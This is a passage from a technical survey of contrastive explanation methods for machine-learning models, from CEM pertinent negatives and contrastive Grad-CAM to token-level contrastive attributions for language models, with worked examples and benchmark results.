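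The choice of base value can change the explanation even when the patient and the classifier stay the same. Suppose the symptom classifier's data came from a clinic where most patients have a fever but no cough or sputum. Having a fever is then the base value, so removing the fever counts as an addition. "No fever" becomes a legitimate pertinent negative, and a search with a cold as its foil would find it. The pertinent positive becomes empty, because the classifier already labels the clinic's typical patient as having flu.

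The same paper adapts CEM to models where only the output probabilities are available. The new version, MACEM, estimates gradients by querying the model at random points near the current one, so it works on decision trees and random forests, which have no useful gradients. It places categories on a scale from 0 to 1 by rarity, so values seen 11, 6 and 1 times become 0, 0.5 and 1. It then rounds to a real category before each query. In one example, a tree had rejected a loan application. The pertinent negative was that the applicant would have got the loan with more money in the checking account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants.

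On five datasets, MACEM's pertinent negatives always changed the class, compared with 9% to 49% for LIME. But LIME doesn't produce pertinent negatives, so the researchers had to construct substitutes from its scores. Ratings by two experts are more informative, because the experts didn't know which method had produced each explanation. One expert in finance and one in neuroscience each rated 50 explanations of a decision tree. They found 39 and 40 of MACEM's pertinent negatives reasonable, against 15 and 18 of LIME's. The gap was smaller for pertinent positives, with 41 and 43 for MACEM against 34 from each expert for LIME.

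Colour images are harder because there is no particular colour that stands for absence. The 2018 paper suggested using the most common pixel value. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* uses a related method, replacing pixels with a blurred version of the image. Luss and colleagues object that changing pixel values can produce images nobody can interpret, and that "adding" to an object by moving its pixels towards the background colour would make the object disappear.

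Their solution is to add concepts instead of pixels. For the photographs of faces, they trained detectors for 11 attributes, such as bangs, heavy makeup and high cheekbones, and a generator of realistic faces. A pertinent negative is a generated face that the model labels differently, in which attributes may increase but shouldn't decrease. For images of skin lesions, which had no labelled attributes, a second network learned features such as size and roundness. The model classified one lesion as a melanoma but would have called it a nevus, an ordinary mole, if it had been rounder.

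The results are much easier to read than scattered pixels, but they depend on the detectors and the generator as well as the model under study. The rule against removals is only a penalty, so the search sometimes breaks it. For example, one explanation of why a face was labelled female involved removing the bangs. The pertinent positives still consist of pieces of the original photograph. On the faces, they used 16 of about 200 pieces on average, compared with 75 for LIME. They always kept the label, while LIME's selection kept it only 30% of the time.

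Hesse and colleagues provide separate evidence that image networks rely on absences. They say a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if the concept's presence lowers the neuron's activation. To test for this, they pasted a small patch into a corner of the 100 images that activated each neuron most. In the network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with the kind of patch that activated the neuron least. In several examples, features of one dog breed suppressed a neuron that responded to a similar breed.

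They reveal such absences by computing the attribution for a class on images of other classes, where the missing concept is present. This wouldn't work on the flu logit in the symptom classifier, because sputum affects only the logit difference between flu and pneumonia.

Overlooking absences has practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on skin images in which every benign lesion came with a colourful patch. They then used a standard technique to stop it from treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. When they moved the patches to the malignant lesions, the network still recognised only 17% of these lesions, apparently because it had learned to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Training against that cue as well raised the figure to 43%.

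Any given sentence lacks almost every word in the language, and most of those words can't be added without making it ungrammatical. MACEM could in principle run on text converted to numbers, but the MACEM paper says it would likely be hard to minimally change a sentence into one of another class. The paper suggests using the search to find important words, then having a person or a language model write a valid sentence with them.

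### Later evaluations

Recent benchmarks include CEM as one counterfactual method among many, so they test its pertinent negatives but not its pertinent positives. In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) compared their own method with CEM on four two-class datasets, running CEM from a public library of counterfactual methods.

| Dataset | Results that changed the class | Average number of features changed |
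|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 74.0% | 2.10 |
| KDD Census (income) | 86.7% | 0.51 |
| Law School (bar exam) | 85.0% | 2.68 |
| Folktables (income) | 54.6% | 0.55 |

CEM changed the fewest features of any method on all four datasets, but it often failed to change the class, in contrast to the 100% success rate reported in 2018. On Folktables, it changed an average of 0.55 features, so it left many inputs unchanged. (The KDD Census figures are inconsistent, because changing the class requires changing at least one feature, so the average should be at least 0.87.) Markou and colleagues argue that changing few features is of little use if the class stays the same.

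They also checked whether the suggested changes were possible in real life. On the Adult dataset, only 22% of CEM's results obeyed the rule that a person's age can't decrease. A search that treats 0 as absent and only adds could never lower someone's age, so this run probably didn't enforce additions in the original sense. If so, the poor scores reflect the library's version more than the 2018 method.

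Trade-offs like this are common among counterfactual methods. *CEL* (2026) compares 14 of them on 18 datasets, and none is best on every measure. For example, some of the methods that made the smallest changes tended to produce inputs unlike any in the data.

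## Contrastive gradients and relevance maps for image classifiers

Many explanations of image classifiers lay a heat map over the image, with the hottest areas counting most towards a chosen class. Unlike a search for pertinent negatives, they don't alter the image. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used of these methods, works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of pattern detectors called channels. Each channel outputs a coarse grid of numbers showing where its pattern appears. In the last of these layers, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class's logit with respect to each channel and averages that gradient over the grid. It then adds up the grids, weighted by these averages, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the image.

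### Why a map for one class isn't enough

A map like this answers "Why P?", but whatever supports P often supports its rivals too. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, show a photograph of a screwdriver that a network rated as 49% screwdriver and 38% syringe. Grad-CAM's maps for the two classes are almost identical.

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested how common this is. They compared the highest-scoring 5% of pixels in the map for a network's top class with those in the map for the runner-up. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below half, which is a lenient standard. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Grad-CAM failed on three of the four networks. It passed on the fourth, DenseNet, but failed there too when they applied it to a different layer. Some overlap is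 expected because the top two classes are often competing names for the same object, but the maps don't show which parts of the object favour which name.

A more basic defect is that the map can change while the predictions stay the same. Wang and Wang (2022) show this for linear models in *Why Not Other Classes?*, and the same thing can happen in the symptom classifier. Suppose we raise the weight on cough from 1 to 6 for all three illnesses. For anyone with a cough, all three logits rise by 5, so the probabilities don't change. But for the patient with a fever and a cough, the flu logit's attribution to cough rises from 1 to 6, well above the 2 for fever.

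The same thing happens in real networks. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, added the same term to every logit of an image network. The term depended only on activity in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. The network's output probabilities stayed the same, but Grad-CAM's maps moved to the top left corner of the picture, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze. Maps computed from the probabilities instead of the logits did not change.

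Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, built two final layers that give identical predictions on every image, and scored their maps on grids of pictures from different classes. The score, the share of positive attribution that falls on the right picture, was 65.7% for one layer and 11.9% for the other. The usual loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, so training with it cannot favour either layer. Gairola and colleagues recommend binary cross-entropy, which is computed separately for each class and so penalises a shift shared by all the class scores. This improves single-class maps, but it requires retraining the final layer, and the maps still leave out the foil.

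Subtracting one class's logit from another's removes the term they share, without any retraining. The methods below all make a comparison of this kind and differ mainly in what they subtract.

### Zebra and non-zebra

An early version builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class's logit back through the network. At each layer, LRP divides each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. A common rule counts only positive contributions. The total score stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels.

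Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, ran LRP on a picture of a zebra and an elephant and got practically the same map for both classes. They attribute this to the set of neurons that can pass relevance back, which is the same whichever class LRP starts from and largely determines the pattern in the map. A neuron can pass relevance back only if it was active and wasn't discarded in a pooling step, which keeps just the largest value in each region.

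Their contrastive version runs LRP twice, once for "zebra" and once for an artificial class, "non-zebra". It subtracts the second map from the first and sets negative values to zero. They tried two ways to construct the non-zebra:

- Divide the zebra's score equally among all the other classes and pass it back from there.
- Keep the zebra's output neuron but reverse the sign of its weights.

On the symptom classifier, the first version splits flu's 3 points from the symptoms into 1.5 for pneumonia and 1.5 for a cold. Passing these back to the symptoms gives 1 to fever and 2 to cough. The original map gave 2 to fever and 1 to cough, so the difference is 1 for fever and −1 for cough, and clipping the negative value leaves only fever. That is a reasonable answer to "Why flu rather than the other illnesses?", though it omits the missing sputum. The second version can't provide a contrast here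 because flu has no negative weights to reverse. It also doesn't use the other classes, so for a zebra it contrasts the evidence for a zebra with the evidence against one, not with the evidence for another animal.

With the zebra and the elephant, both versions highlighted only the animal in question. Gu and colleagues also covered a small patch around the most strongly highlighted point in each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how far the activation of the correct class fell. On AlexNet, it fell by 0.16 for LRP and by 0.21 and 0.20 for the contrastive versions. On VGG16, the gain was small, from 0.37 to 0.38 and 0.39, and an older method, guided backpropagation, did better than all of them, at 0.45. Guided backpropagation is known for drawing much the same map for every class, so the test evidently doesn't reward contrast. It measures how much the patch mattered to the correct class,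 but not whether it mattered more to that class than to another.

Treating all the other classes alike can also produce a wrong explanation. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) gives a small example in which the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of the neuron that mattered, and the method attributes the output to the wrong input. Gu and colleagues concede that their maps still look similar for similar classes, where a contrast would be most useful.

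### Contrastive Grad-CAM

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, by Prabhushankar and colleagues, lets the user name the foil. It keeps Grad-CAM's procedure but replaces the logit with the cross-entropy loss (the error that training reduces), calculated as if the foil were the correct answer. For a picture of a spoonbill, Grad-CAM highlights the bird's body. With a flamingo as the foil, the contrastive map highlights the neck, because a flamingo's is longer and S-shaped. Other maps highlight the roof for a convertible versus a coupé, and the snout for a bull mastiff versus a boxer.

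It takes a short calculation to see what this loss measures. Write p(k) for the probability of class k and g(k) for the gradient of its logit. The loss for a foil Q is −log p(Q), which equals the logarithm of the softmax total minus Q's logit. Its gradient is therefore

p(1)g(1) + p(2)g(2) + … + p(N)g(N) − g(Q).

This is the probability-weighted sum of all the class gradients, minus the foil's. If the model is nearly certain of the fact P, then p(P) is close to 1, the sum is close to g(P), and the result is close to g(P) − g(Q), the gradient of the logit difference. With three or more classes and a less certain model, other classes get mixed in. (With only two classes, the result is always proportional to the gradient of the logit difference.)

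For the patient with a fever and a cough, the model gives flu a probability of only 63%. The logit difference between flu and pneumonia has a gradient of 0 for fever and −3 for sputum, whereas the cross-entropy gradient is −0.28 for fever and −2.31 for sputum. The −0.28 arises because a fever makes pneumonia more probable by taking probability away from the third illness, a cold, without making pneumonia more probable relative to flu. With a cold as the foil, the cross-entropy gradient is 1.72 for fever and 0.69 for sputum, although sputum has no effect on the logit difference between flu and a cold.

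The fact, P, has no special role in the formula, which uses only its probability. In effect, the method answers "Why not Q?", which is close to "Why P rather than Q?" only when P has nearly all the probability.

Changing the foil may also affect the map less than one would hope. Prabhushankar and colleagues took a picture of a dog and a cat that the network labelled "bull mastiff", computed a map for each of the 999 possible foils, and found that most of the maps were the same. The dog's face ruled out both a golf ball and a minibus, for example. Only classes that look like a bull mastiff, such as the boxer, produced a more specific map. The formula partly explains this, because the weighted sum is identical for all 999 foils and only g(Q) varies. The finding comes from one picture, and Prabhushankar and colleagues don't report how many foils it covers or how alike the maps had to be to count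 as the same.

If the user sets the foil equal to the fact, the map shows what keeps the model from being fully confident. In this picture, it highlighted the cat.

The same paper extends the idea to a network that rates image quality from 0 to 1. A compressed picture of a lighthouse scored 0.58. The map for "Why 0.58 rather than 0.75?" highlights distortion in the lighthouse, while the map for "Why 0.58 rather than 1?" also highlights the cliff and parts of the sky. The loss is the squared difference between the score P and the foil Q, so its gradient is the gradient of the score multiplied by 2(P − Q). For any one patch of the image, the foil can therefore change only the strength and sign of the map. The paper offers only visual evidence and does not test numerically whether the highlighted regions affect the choice between fact and foil.

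### Mean, max and weighted contrast

When nobody names a foil, a method has to combine the other classes somehow. Wang and Wang compare three ways of doing it:

- Mean contrast subtracts the plain average of the other classes' gradients.
- Max contrast subtracts the gradient of the highest-scoring other class.
- Weighted contrast subtracts an average in which each class counts according to its softmax probability among the classes other than the fact.

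The table applies all three to our patient. Of the probability not assigned to flu, pneumonia has 62% and a cold has 38%.

| | Fever | Cough | Sputum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu logit alone | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean contrast | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Max contrast | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.76 | 0 | −1.87 |

All three give cough a weight of 0, and would still do so if we raised its weight for every illness. Max contrast is the logit difference with the runner-up, so only it answers "Why flu rather than pneumonia?" exactly. The other two also include the cold, which gives fever its weight in them.

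With many classes, mean contrast adds almost nothing to ordinary Grad-CAM. On a dataset of 200 bird species, Wang and Wang found that the two look nearly the same, because the other 199 species largely cancel out. With max contrast, the maps for the top two classes are exact opposites and ignore the third class. In one picture, the bird's head supported both the top class, a groove-billed ani, and the third, a shiny cowbird, and weighted contrast showed that it supported the cowbird more.

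Weighted contrast sounds laborious, since it appears to require a separate gradient for each class. But it is the same, up to a constant factor, as the gradient of the fact's probability, which takes a single backward pass. Raising P's own logit by a tiny amount raises p(P) by p(P)(1 − p(P)) times that amount. Raising the logit of another class s lowers p(P) by p(P)p(s) times that amount. By the chain rule, the gradient of p(P) is

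p(P)(1 − p(P))g(P) − p(P) × the sum of p(s)g(s) over the other classes.

Taking p(P)(1 − p(P)) outside the brackets leaves

g(P) − the sum of [p(s) / (1 − p(P))] g(s).

The fraction in square brackets is class s's share of the probability not assigned to P, which is exactly the weight of s in weighted contrast. For our patient, the factor outside the brackets is about 0.23, so the gradient of flu's probability is about 0.18 for fever and −0.44 for sputum. This factor shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain, but it doesn't affect a heat map that a program rescales before display. The same algebra shows that contrastive Grad-CAM computes the weighted contrast of the foil, multiplied by a different factor and with the sign reversed.

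The equivalence also explains why the maps Lerma and Lucas computed from probabilities withstood their manipulation, and it means that people have been computing contrastive maps without knowing it. Wang and Wang complain that popular software often starts from the logit even for methods designed to explain the probability, and that researchers rarely say which they used.

CASE, a method by Williamson and colleagues, removes shared evidence differently. It averages the gradients of the classes that the network most often confuses with the target class, then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as that average. This projection doesn't cancel equal weights. With pneumonia and a cold as the confused classes, the scores for flu are 1.29 for fever, 0.29 for cough and −1.06 for sputum. Cough still gets some credit, and adding the same amount to every illness's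 cough weight would change all three scores.

CASE nevertheless passed the overlap test on all four networks. It did less well when Williamson and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the model's confidence fell. On VGG19, the average fall was 0.13 for CASE and 0.15 for two ordinary methods. Williamson and colleagues point out that the regions that distinguish two classes are not necessarily those that contribute most to the model's confidence.

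Even after subtraction, Grad-CAM can't show that a feature is missing unless some channel responds to the gap, which is the same limit the simple attribution we started with had. The weights in the table include the missing sputum, but Grad-CAM multiplies each weight by the channel's activity, so a pattern that no channel detected gets no heat. A deep network may have channels that respond to gaps, which might be why contrastive Grad-CAM could highlight the missing lower part of an arrow on a traffic sign.

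### The blurring test and its reproduction

Wang and Wang tested weighted contrast on five datasets with similar-looking classes (birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars). They selected images where the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1, kept only the regions that a map marked as supporting a class (or only those marked as opposing it), and blurred or masked the rest. They then measured the class's relative probability, which is its share of the top two classes' combined probability.

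Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test on the birds in 2025. They ensured both methods altered the same number of pixels, and they wrote their own code because the original paper didn't link to any. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM with blurring. Before blurring, the top class had a relative probability of 0.71 in both studies, and the runner-up had 0.29.

| Regions kept | Ordinary, 2022 | Weighted, 2022 | Ordinary, 2025 | Weighted, 2025 |
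|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting the top class | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Opposing the top class | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Supporting the runner-up | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Opposing the runner-up | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The two maps differ most clearly for the runner-up class. In the 2022 results, the ordinary map's "supporting" and "opposing" regions had practically the same effect, and both raised the runner-up's share. With the weighted map, the supporting regions alone made the runner-up the clear winner.

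Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the numerical results well, but their heat maps had much larger negative areas than the originals. They couldn't determine why, because the original paper doesn't describe how its heat maps were drawn. This matters because the heat map is what a user sees. They also had to correct an equation and a setting before they could reproduce another experiment, which changed pixels slightly in the direction given by each explanation. With those corrections, they confirmed the main result that weighted and max contrast raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy, while the ordinary gradient mostly raised the logit.

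Their most serious objection is that weighted contrast follows the gradient of a probability, so it should be expected to beat a logit-based map in a test scored by probability. I think the objection is sound, but the test still has some value, because blurring half a picture is a much bigger change than a gradient describes and the method could have failed. Neither study included max contrast in the blurring test, though it was the obvious competitor because it follows the logit difference between the top two classes, and relative probability depends only on that difference.

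Weighted contrast helps less when one class dominates. For images where the runner-up had a probability below 0.1, keeping the supporting regions gave 0.98 with either map. For the opposing regions, the figures were 0.44 with the ordinary map and 0.35 with the weighted one. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the remaining probability is spread over many unlikely classes whose maps cancel out. They add that a contrast with one particular class can still be useful, for instance when the model is confidently wrong and a developer wants to compare its answer with the correct one.

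They also tried the method on a vision transformer, a type of network that divides the image into patches and lets every patch influence every other. Most of the Grad-CAM maps made no sense, with or without the contrast. A technique that traces the influence between patches worked better, and in an image of pad thai it separated the noodles from the rice.

### Contrasting groups of classes

Pictures often contain several objects, and contrasting one class with all the others then mixes two questions. Xie and colleagues use a photograph for which a network's top classes were cello, acoustic guitar, banjo, violin and electric guitar. Cello and violin are competing names for the object on the right, while the other three compete for the one on the left. "Why cello rather than banjo?" is therefore mostly about where to look, whereas "Why cello rather than violin?" is about what the object is.

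Their method therefore contrasts classes in two stages, using groups prepared beforehand. To form the groups, it runs the classifier on many images and puts together classes that tend to appear together among the top predictions. For a new image, it first contrasts each group with the others to find the relevant region, and then contrasts the classes within a group using only that region. In the example, the bottom of the instrument's body supports cello over violin, and the middle of the strings supports violin over cello. The groups reflect which classes the network confuses, so they can differ from groups based on dictionary meanings. For example, screwdriver and syringe end up close together, as do computer mouse and keyboard, which often appear in the same picture.

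Xie and colleagues define a group's logit as the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its members' logits. Its gradient is the average of the members' gradients, weighted by probability. So when the underlying map is a plain gradient, the second stage is Wang and Wang's weighted contrast restricted to one group, apart from the clipping of negative values.

To test the two-stage method, they deleted the pixels with the highest relevance and tracked the probability of the class multiplied by one minus the probability of its rivals. If a contrastive map is good, deleting these pixels should make the product fall quickly. On 10,000 ImageNet images, using Grad-CAM and ResNet50, the weighted drop averaged 0.082 for the two-stage method and 0.068 for separate maps.

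In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) criticise these scores for counting only pixels at least half as hot as the hottest one, which makes maps with different spreads of heat hard to compare, and for multiplying the probabilities, which makes the result hard to interpret. They propose subtracting one class's probability from the other's while removing from 10% to 90% of the pixels. As part of their case, they note that a method they consider the best came only third on the older score. This is weak evidence, because they judge that method best largely from the new scores and how the maps look.

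Xie and colleagues also asked 120 students to match two heat maps with two class names. Half were postgraduates who had trained image networks, and half were first-year undergraduates who had not. With separate maps, the two groups were right 45% and 40% of the time, no better than the 50% expected from guessing. With the two-stage maps, they were right 83% and 75% of the time. The maps became easier to tell apart, but a student can match a map of a red cross with "ambulance" from general knowledge, so a plausible map could score well even if the network had relied on something else.

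### Contrasting an image with other images

All these methods contrast two labels for one image. *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead contrasts the image with a reference group of other images, so it can answer questions about object contrasts. The user might choose all the training images of the foil class as the reference group, or images of the same class as the image being explained.

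DiffCAM describes each image by its average activity in every channel of the last convolutional layer. If z is this list of numbers for the image, μ is the reference group's average and S measures how much the group varies, the channel weights are

w = S⁻¹(z − μ).

DiffCAM gives a channel a large weight if the image differs from the group in a feature that varies little within the group. It then adds up the channels' grids with these weights, as Grad-CAM does.

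Li and colleagues motivate DiffCAM with a model that predicts whether a student will pass a language test from earlier reading and writing scores, and relies more on writing. One student predicted to fail writes as well as the average student who passes, but reads badly. Grad-CAM would attribute the predicted failure to the writing score, because the prediction is most sensitive to it. DiffCAM attributes the predicted failure to the reading score, which is what distinguishes this student from those who pass.

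DiffCAM's answer is better in this case, but its formula for w doesn't include the classifier's final weights. If none of the pneumonia patients in a clinic had a cough, DiffCAM would give cough a very large weight when comparing our patient with them, even though cough adds the same amount to every illness's logit. DiffCAM finds a difference in the features that the network computes, but the network's decision may not depend on that difference. Because DiffCAM doesn't use the final weights, it also works on networks that have no classes, such as those trained on unlabelled images.

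The method can also compare an image with others of its own class. When a network misread some handwritten zeros, mostly as sixes, Li and colleagues used ordinary zeros as the reference group. The maps highlighted breaks in the loop and stray curves, which are plausible causes of the mistakes.

Most of the numerical tests check whether the map finds an object, not whether it explains a contrast. On ImageNet, DiffCAM performed about as well as the best older method. On chest X-rays with pneumonia, it matched the marked areas slightly better than Grad-CAM, scoring 0.49 against 0.47 on a scale up to 1. A more relevant test used pairs of similar bird species and checked whether the maps picked out the body parts that differ between them. DiffCAM's precision was 0.61, compared with 0.60 for the best earlier method. But the correct answers in this test came from people's annotations of the birds,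 so an accurate map would score poorly if the network told the species apart by the background.

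## Why a language model chose one token over another

A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so a single choice depends on many distinctions at once. Given the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". The next word has to be a verb ending in "-ing", and it should be something that dogs do and that a person might want stopped. A map of the logit for "barking" combines the evidence for all three properties.

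Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found that such a map usually gives the most weight to the last token of the prompt, which here is "from". That token rules out "bark" and "barked", but it is just as good a reason for "crying" or "walking" as for "barking". When "crying" was the foil, the map highlighted "dog", and when "walking" was the foil, it highlighted "stop".

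### Three contrastive measures

A language model represents each input token by a list of numbers called an embedding, so the gradient for one token is a list of the same length. Yin and Neubig took three existing ways of turning this list into one score per token and applied them to D, the logit of the fact minus the logit of the foil. For a token with embedding e, G is the gradient of D with respect to e.

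- Contrastive gradient norm: |G₁| + |G₂| + …
- Contrastive gradient times input: G₁e₁ + G₂e₂ + …
- Contrastive erasure: D for the full prompt − D with e set to zero

The gradient norm is never negative, so it shows that a token matters to the contrast but not which of the two outputs it favours. The other two scores have a sign, which shows the direction. Erasure measures an actual change in the output, which the gradients only estimate, but it needs a separate run of the model for every token in the prompt.

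The two signed measures miss absent symptoms, as the simple attribution did in the symptom classifier. For the patient with a fever and a cough, gradient times input is the same as that attribution, so it again gives every symptom a 0 for flu against pneumonia. Erasure also gives every symptom a 0, because there is no sputum to erase. The gradient norm turns the gradient of −3 for sputum into 3, so it identifies the missing symptom but no longer shows that sputum would favour pneumonia.

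Even that works only because sputum is one of the classifier's inputs. A word missing from a prompt isn't an input, so if the model preferred "barking" to "walking" because nobody had mentioned a leash, none of the three measures could score "leash".

### Agreement with grammar

To test the maps, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in one or two words. "Many teenagers were helping themselves" becomes ungrammatical if it ends in "herself", and the word that decides this is "teenagers". For each type of pair, or paradigm, they wrote a rule that finds the deciding word and checked how high it ranked in each map. One of their scores, the mean reciprocal rank, is the average over the sentences of 1 divided by the deciding word's rank, so a sentence where that word ranks third scores 1/3. They describe 12 paradigms but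 report results for 11.

On GPT-2, contrast improved this score for all three measures in the seven paradigms where the deciding word was, on average, two to four tokens back. In the paradigm with the teenagers, gradient times input scored 0.50 without contrast, which was worse than a random ranking (0.74), and 0.86 with it.

In the other four paradigms, the deciding word was usually the one right before the choice. Contrast lowered the scores of both gradient measures in all four, and the score of erasure in two. Part of this loss is only apparent, because a map that nearly always points to the last token gets a perfect score whenever that token is the answer. But some of it is real. For choices like "mouse" or "mice" after "this", contrastive erasure scored 0.35, below the 0.44 of a random ranking, although "this" is the only word that bears on the choice.

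The results for GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, were more mixed. Contrast helped erasure in nine of the 11 paradigms but hurt gradient times input in eight, and that method's average barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.57.

High scores also show only that a map is plausible, since the rules encode what a grammarian would look at. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, dropped two of the paradigms for this reason. In "Many people have hidden away", the model could choose "have" over "has" because of either "many" or "people", and a map that faithfully showed it relying on "many" would score lower.

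### Predicting what GPT-2 will choose

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the maps help people predict the model's choices. Ten graduate students in machine learning read the start of a sentence and chose which of two words, such as "son" or "brother", GPT-2 had preferred. They saw either no explanation or one of four kinds of map. GPT-2 was wrong in half of the examples, so a student who always picked the correct word would have predicted its choice only 50% of the time. The students gave 4,000 answers in total.

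| Explanation | Correct predictions | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

These gains are very small. Each row is based on about 800 answers, so contrast added 13 correct predictions for gradient times input and 12 for erasure. Yin and Neubig call the improvement significant. Their regression, which allows for differences between participants and between word pairs, estimates it at 1.5 percentage points with a p-value of 0.050, which is at the usual threshold for significance. A simpler calculation that treats all answers as independent gives weaker evidence, because the combined gain of 25 correct predictions would have a standard error of about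 27.

When GPT-2 was wrong, people predicted its choice with close to chance accuracy even when they saw contrastive maps, and those are the cases a developer would most want to foresee. Contrast had its biggest effect on people's opinions of the maps. It raised the share of erasure maps that people called useful by 18 points, while the accuracy of their predictions rose by 1.5 points.

### Foils that share evidence

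There are tens of thousands of possible foils, too many for anyone to look at a map for each one, so Yin and Neubig asked which foils lead to similar maps. They took the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech as facts. For each fact, they computed maps against 10,000 foils in 500 Wikipedia sentences, then used a standard algorithm to group foils with similar maps.

Many of the groups match grammatical distinctions. When the fact was "he", one group was "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". When it was "page", one group contained plural nouns as different as "icons", "teeth" and "stairs". Similar embeddings alone don't explain these groups, because the nearest neighbours of "she" include "he", "they" and "we". GPT-2 apparently uses much the same words in the prompt to rule out every feminine pronoun, so one foil can represent the group.

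The maps also suggested why GPT-2 makes some of its mistakes. When it chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, the influential words often included a gender-neutral name. Some groups were less coherent. One group for "five" contained common words such as "the", "to" and "not", which share little except that they aren't what follows "From the age of".

### ALTI-Logit

Ferrando and colleagues replaced gradients with a method that breaks down the model's own calculation. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps a vector for each position in the text, and every layer adds to it. A candidate token's logit is the dot product of the last position's final vector and a fixed vector for that token. Because the final vector is the sum of what the layers added, the logit can be split into the part each addition contributed. The additions made by attention layers, which carry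 information between positions, can be split further by the position the information came from.

By the middle layers, the vector at each position mixes information from several words. A method called ALTI estimates each word's share. In one of Ferrando and colleagues' examples, the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". If the word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The contrastive version also calculates the word's score for the foil and subtracts it from this one.

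The table compares the contrastive version of each method on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) by the mean reciprocal rank of the deciding word.

| Choice | Distance in tokens | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Erasure | ALTI-Logit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "herself" or "himself" | 3.2 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Singular or plural noun after "this" or "these" | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
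| "also" or "ever" after "even" | 3.2 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Singular or plural verb, with another noun in between | 3.9 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Singular or plural verb, hardest set | 16.4 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

ALTI-Logit's advantage is clearest for verbs whose subject is further back. It scores below random only in the third row, which may reflect a problem with the test more than with the method. "Even Danielle ever leaves" is wrong because it has no word such as "not" to license "ever", but the rule for this paradigm counts "even" as the deciding word.

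ALTI-Logit also leaves part of the contrast unexplained, because it divides the attention layers' contribution among the input words but not the contribution of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Ferrando and colleagues found units in the feed-forward layers that favour singular nouns after "this" or "that", so the words' scores may not add up to the full logit difference.

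### Which output number to explain

An attribution starts from a number at the model's output. For a language model, the raw logit is a poor choice because only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) shows how badly this choice can distort an attribution. GPT-2's logits lie around −100, and layer-wise relevance propagation preserves the total it starts from, so it ends up explaining the −100 instead of the gaps between logits.

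One test of AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, blanked out a sentence's tokens one way from most to least relevant and the other way from least to most. If the relevance scores are faithful, the probability of the predicted word should fall faster when the most relevant tokens go first. When AttnLRP started from the predicted word's raw logit, this happened for 6% of sentences. A random ranking would pass on about half, so the scores ranked the tokens in nearly reverse order. When AttnLRP started from that logit minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary, it passed on 99%.

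Subtracting the average logit is the same as Wang and Wang's mean contrast, apart from a factor very close to 1. It removes the arbitrary offset, but it compares "barking" with an average of every token in the vocabulary, most of which nobody would have considered. A logit difference also removes the offset, and it lets the user choose which token to compare "barking" with.

Probabilities and their logarithms have no offset, but they also give different explanations. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) used Integrated Gradients to explain the same tokens from OLMoE's answers to 120 factual questions, starting from the logit, the probability and the log-probability. The three resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was lowest between probability and log-probability.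 Their gradients at any one input differ only by a scaling factor, but Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a path from a blank input to the real one, and that factor changes along the path.

The difference between the logits of the chosen token and the foil always equals the difference between their log-probabilities, so a method that explains this difference can use either. Some methods instead use the difference between the two probabilities, which is a different quantity.

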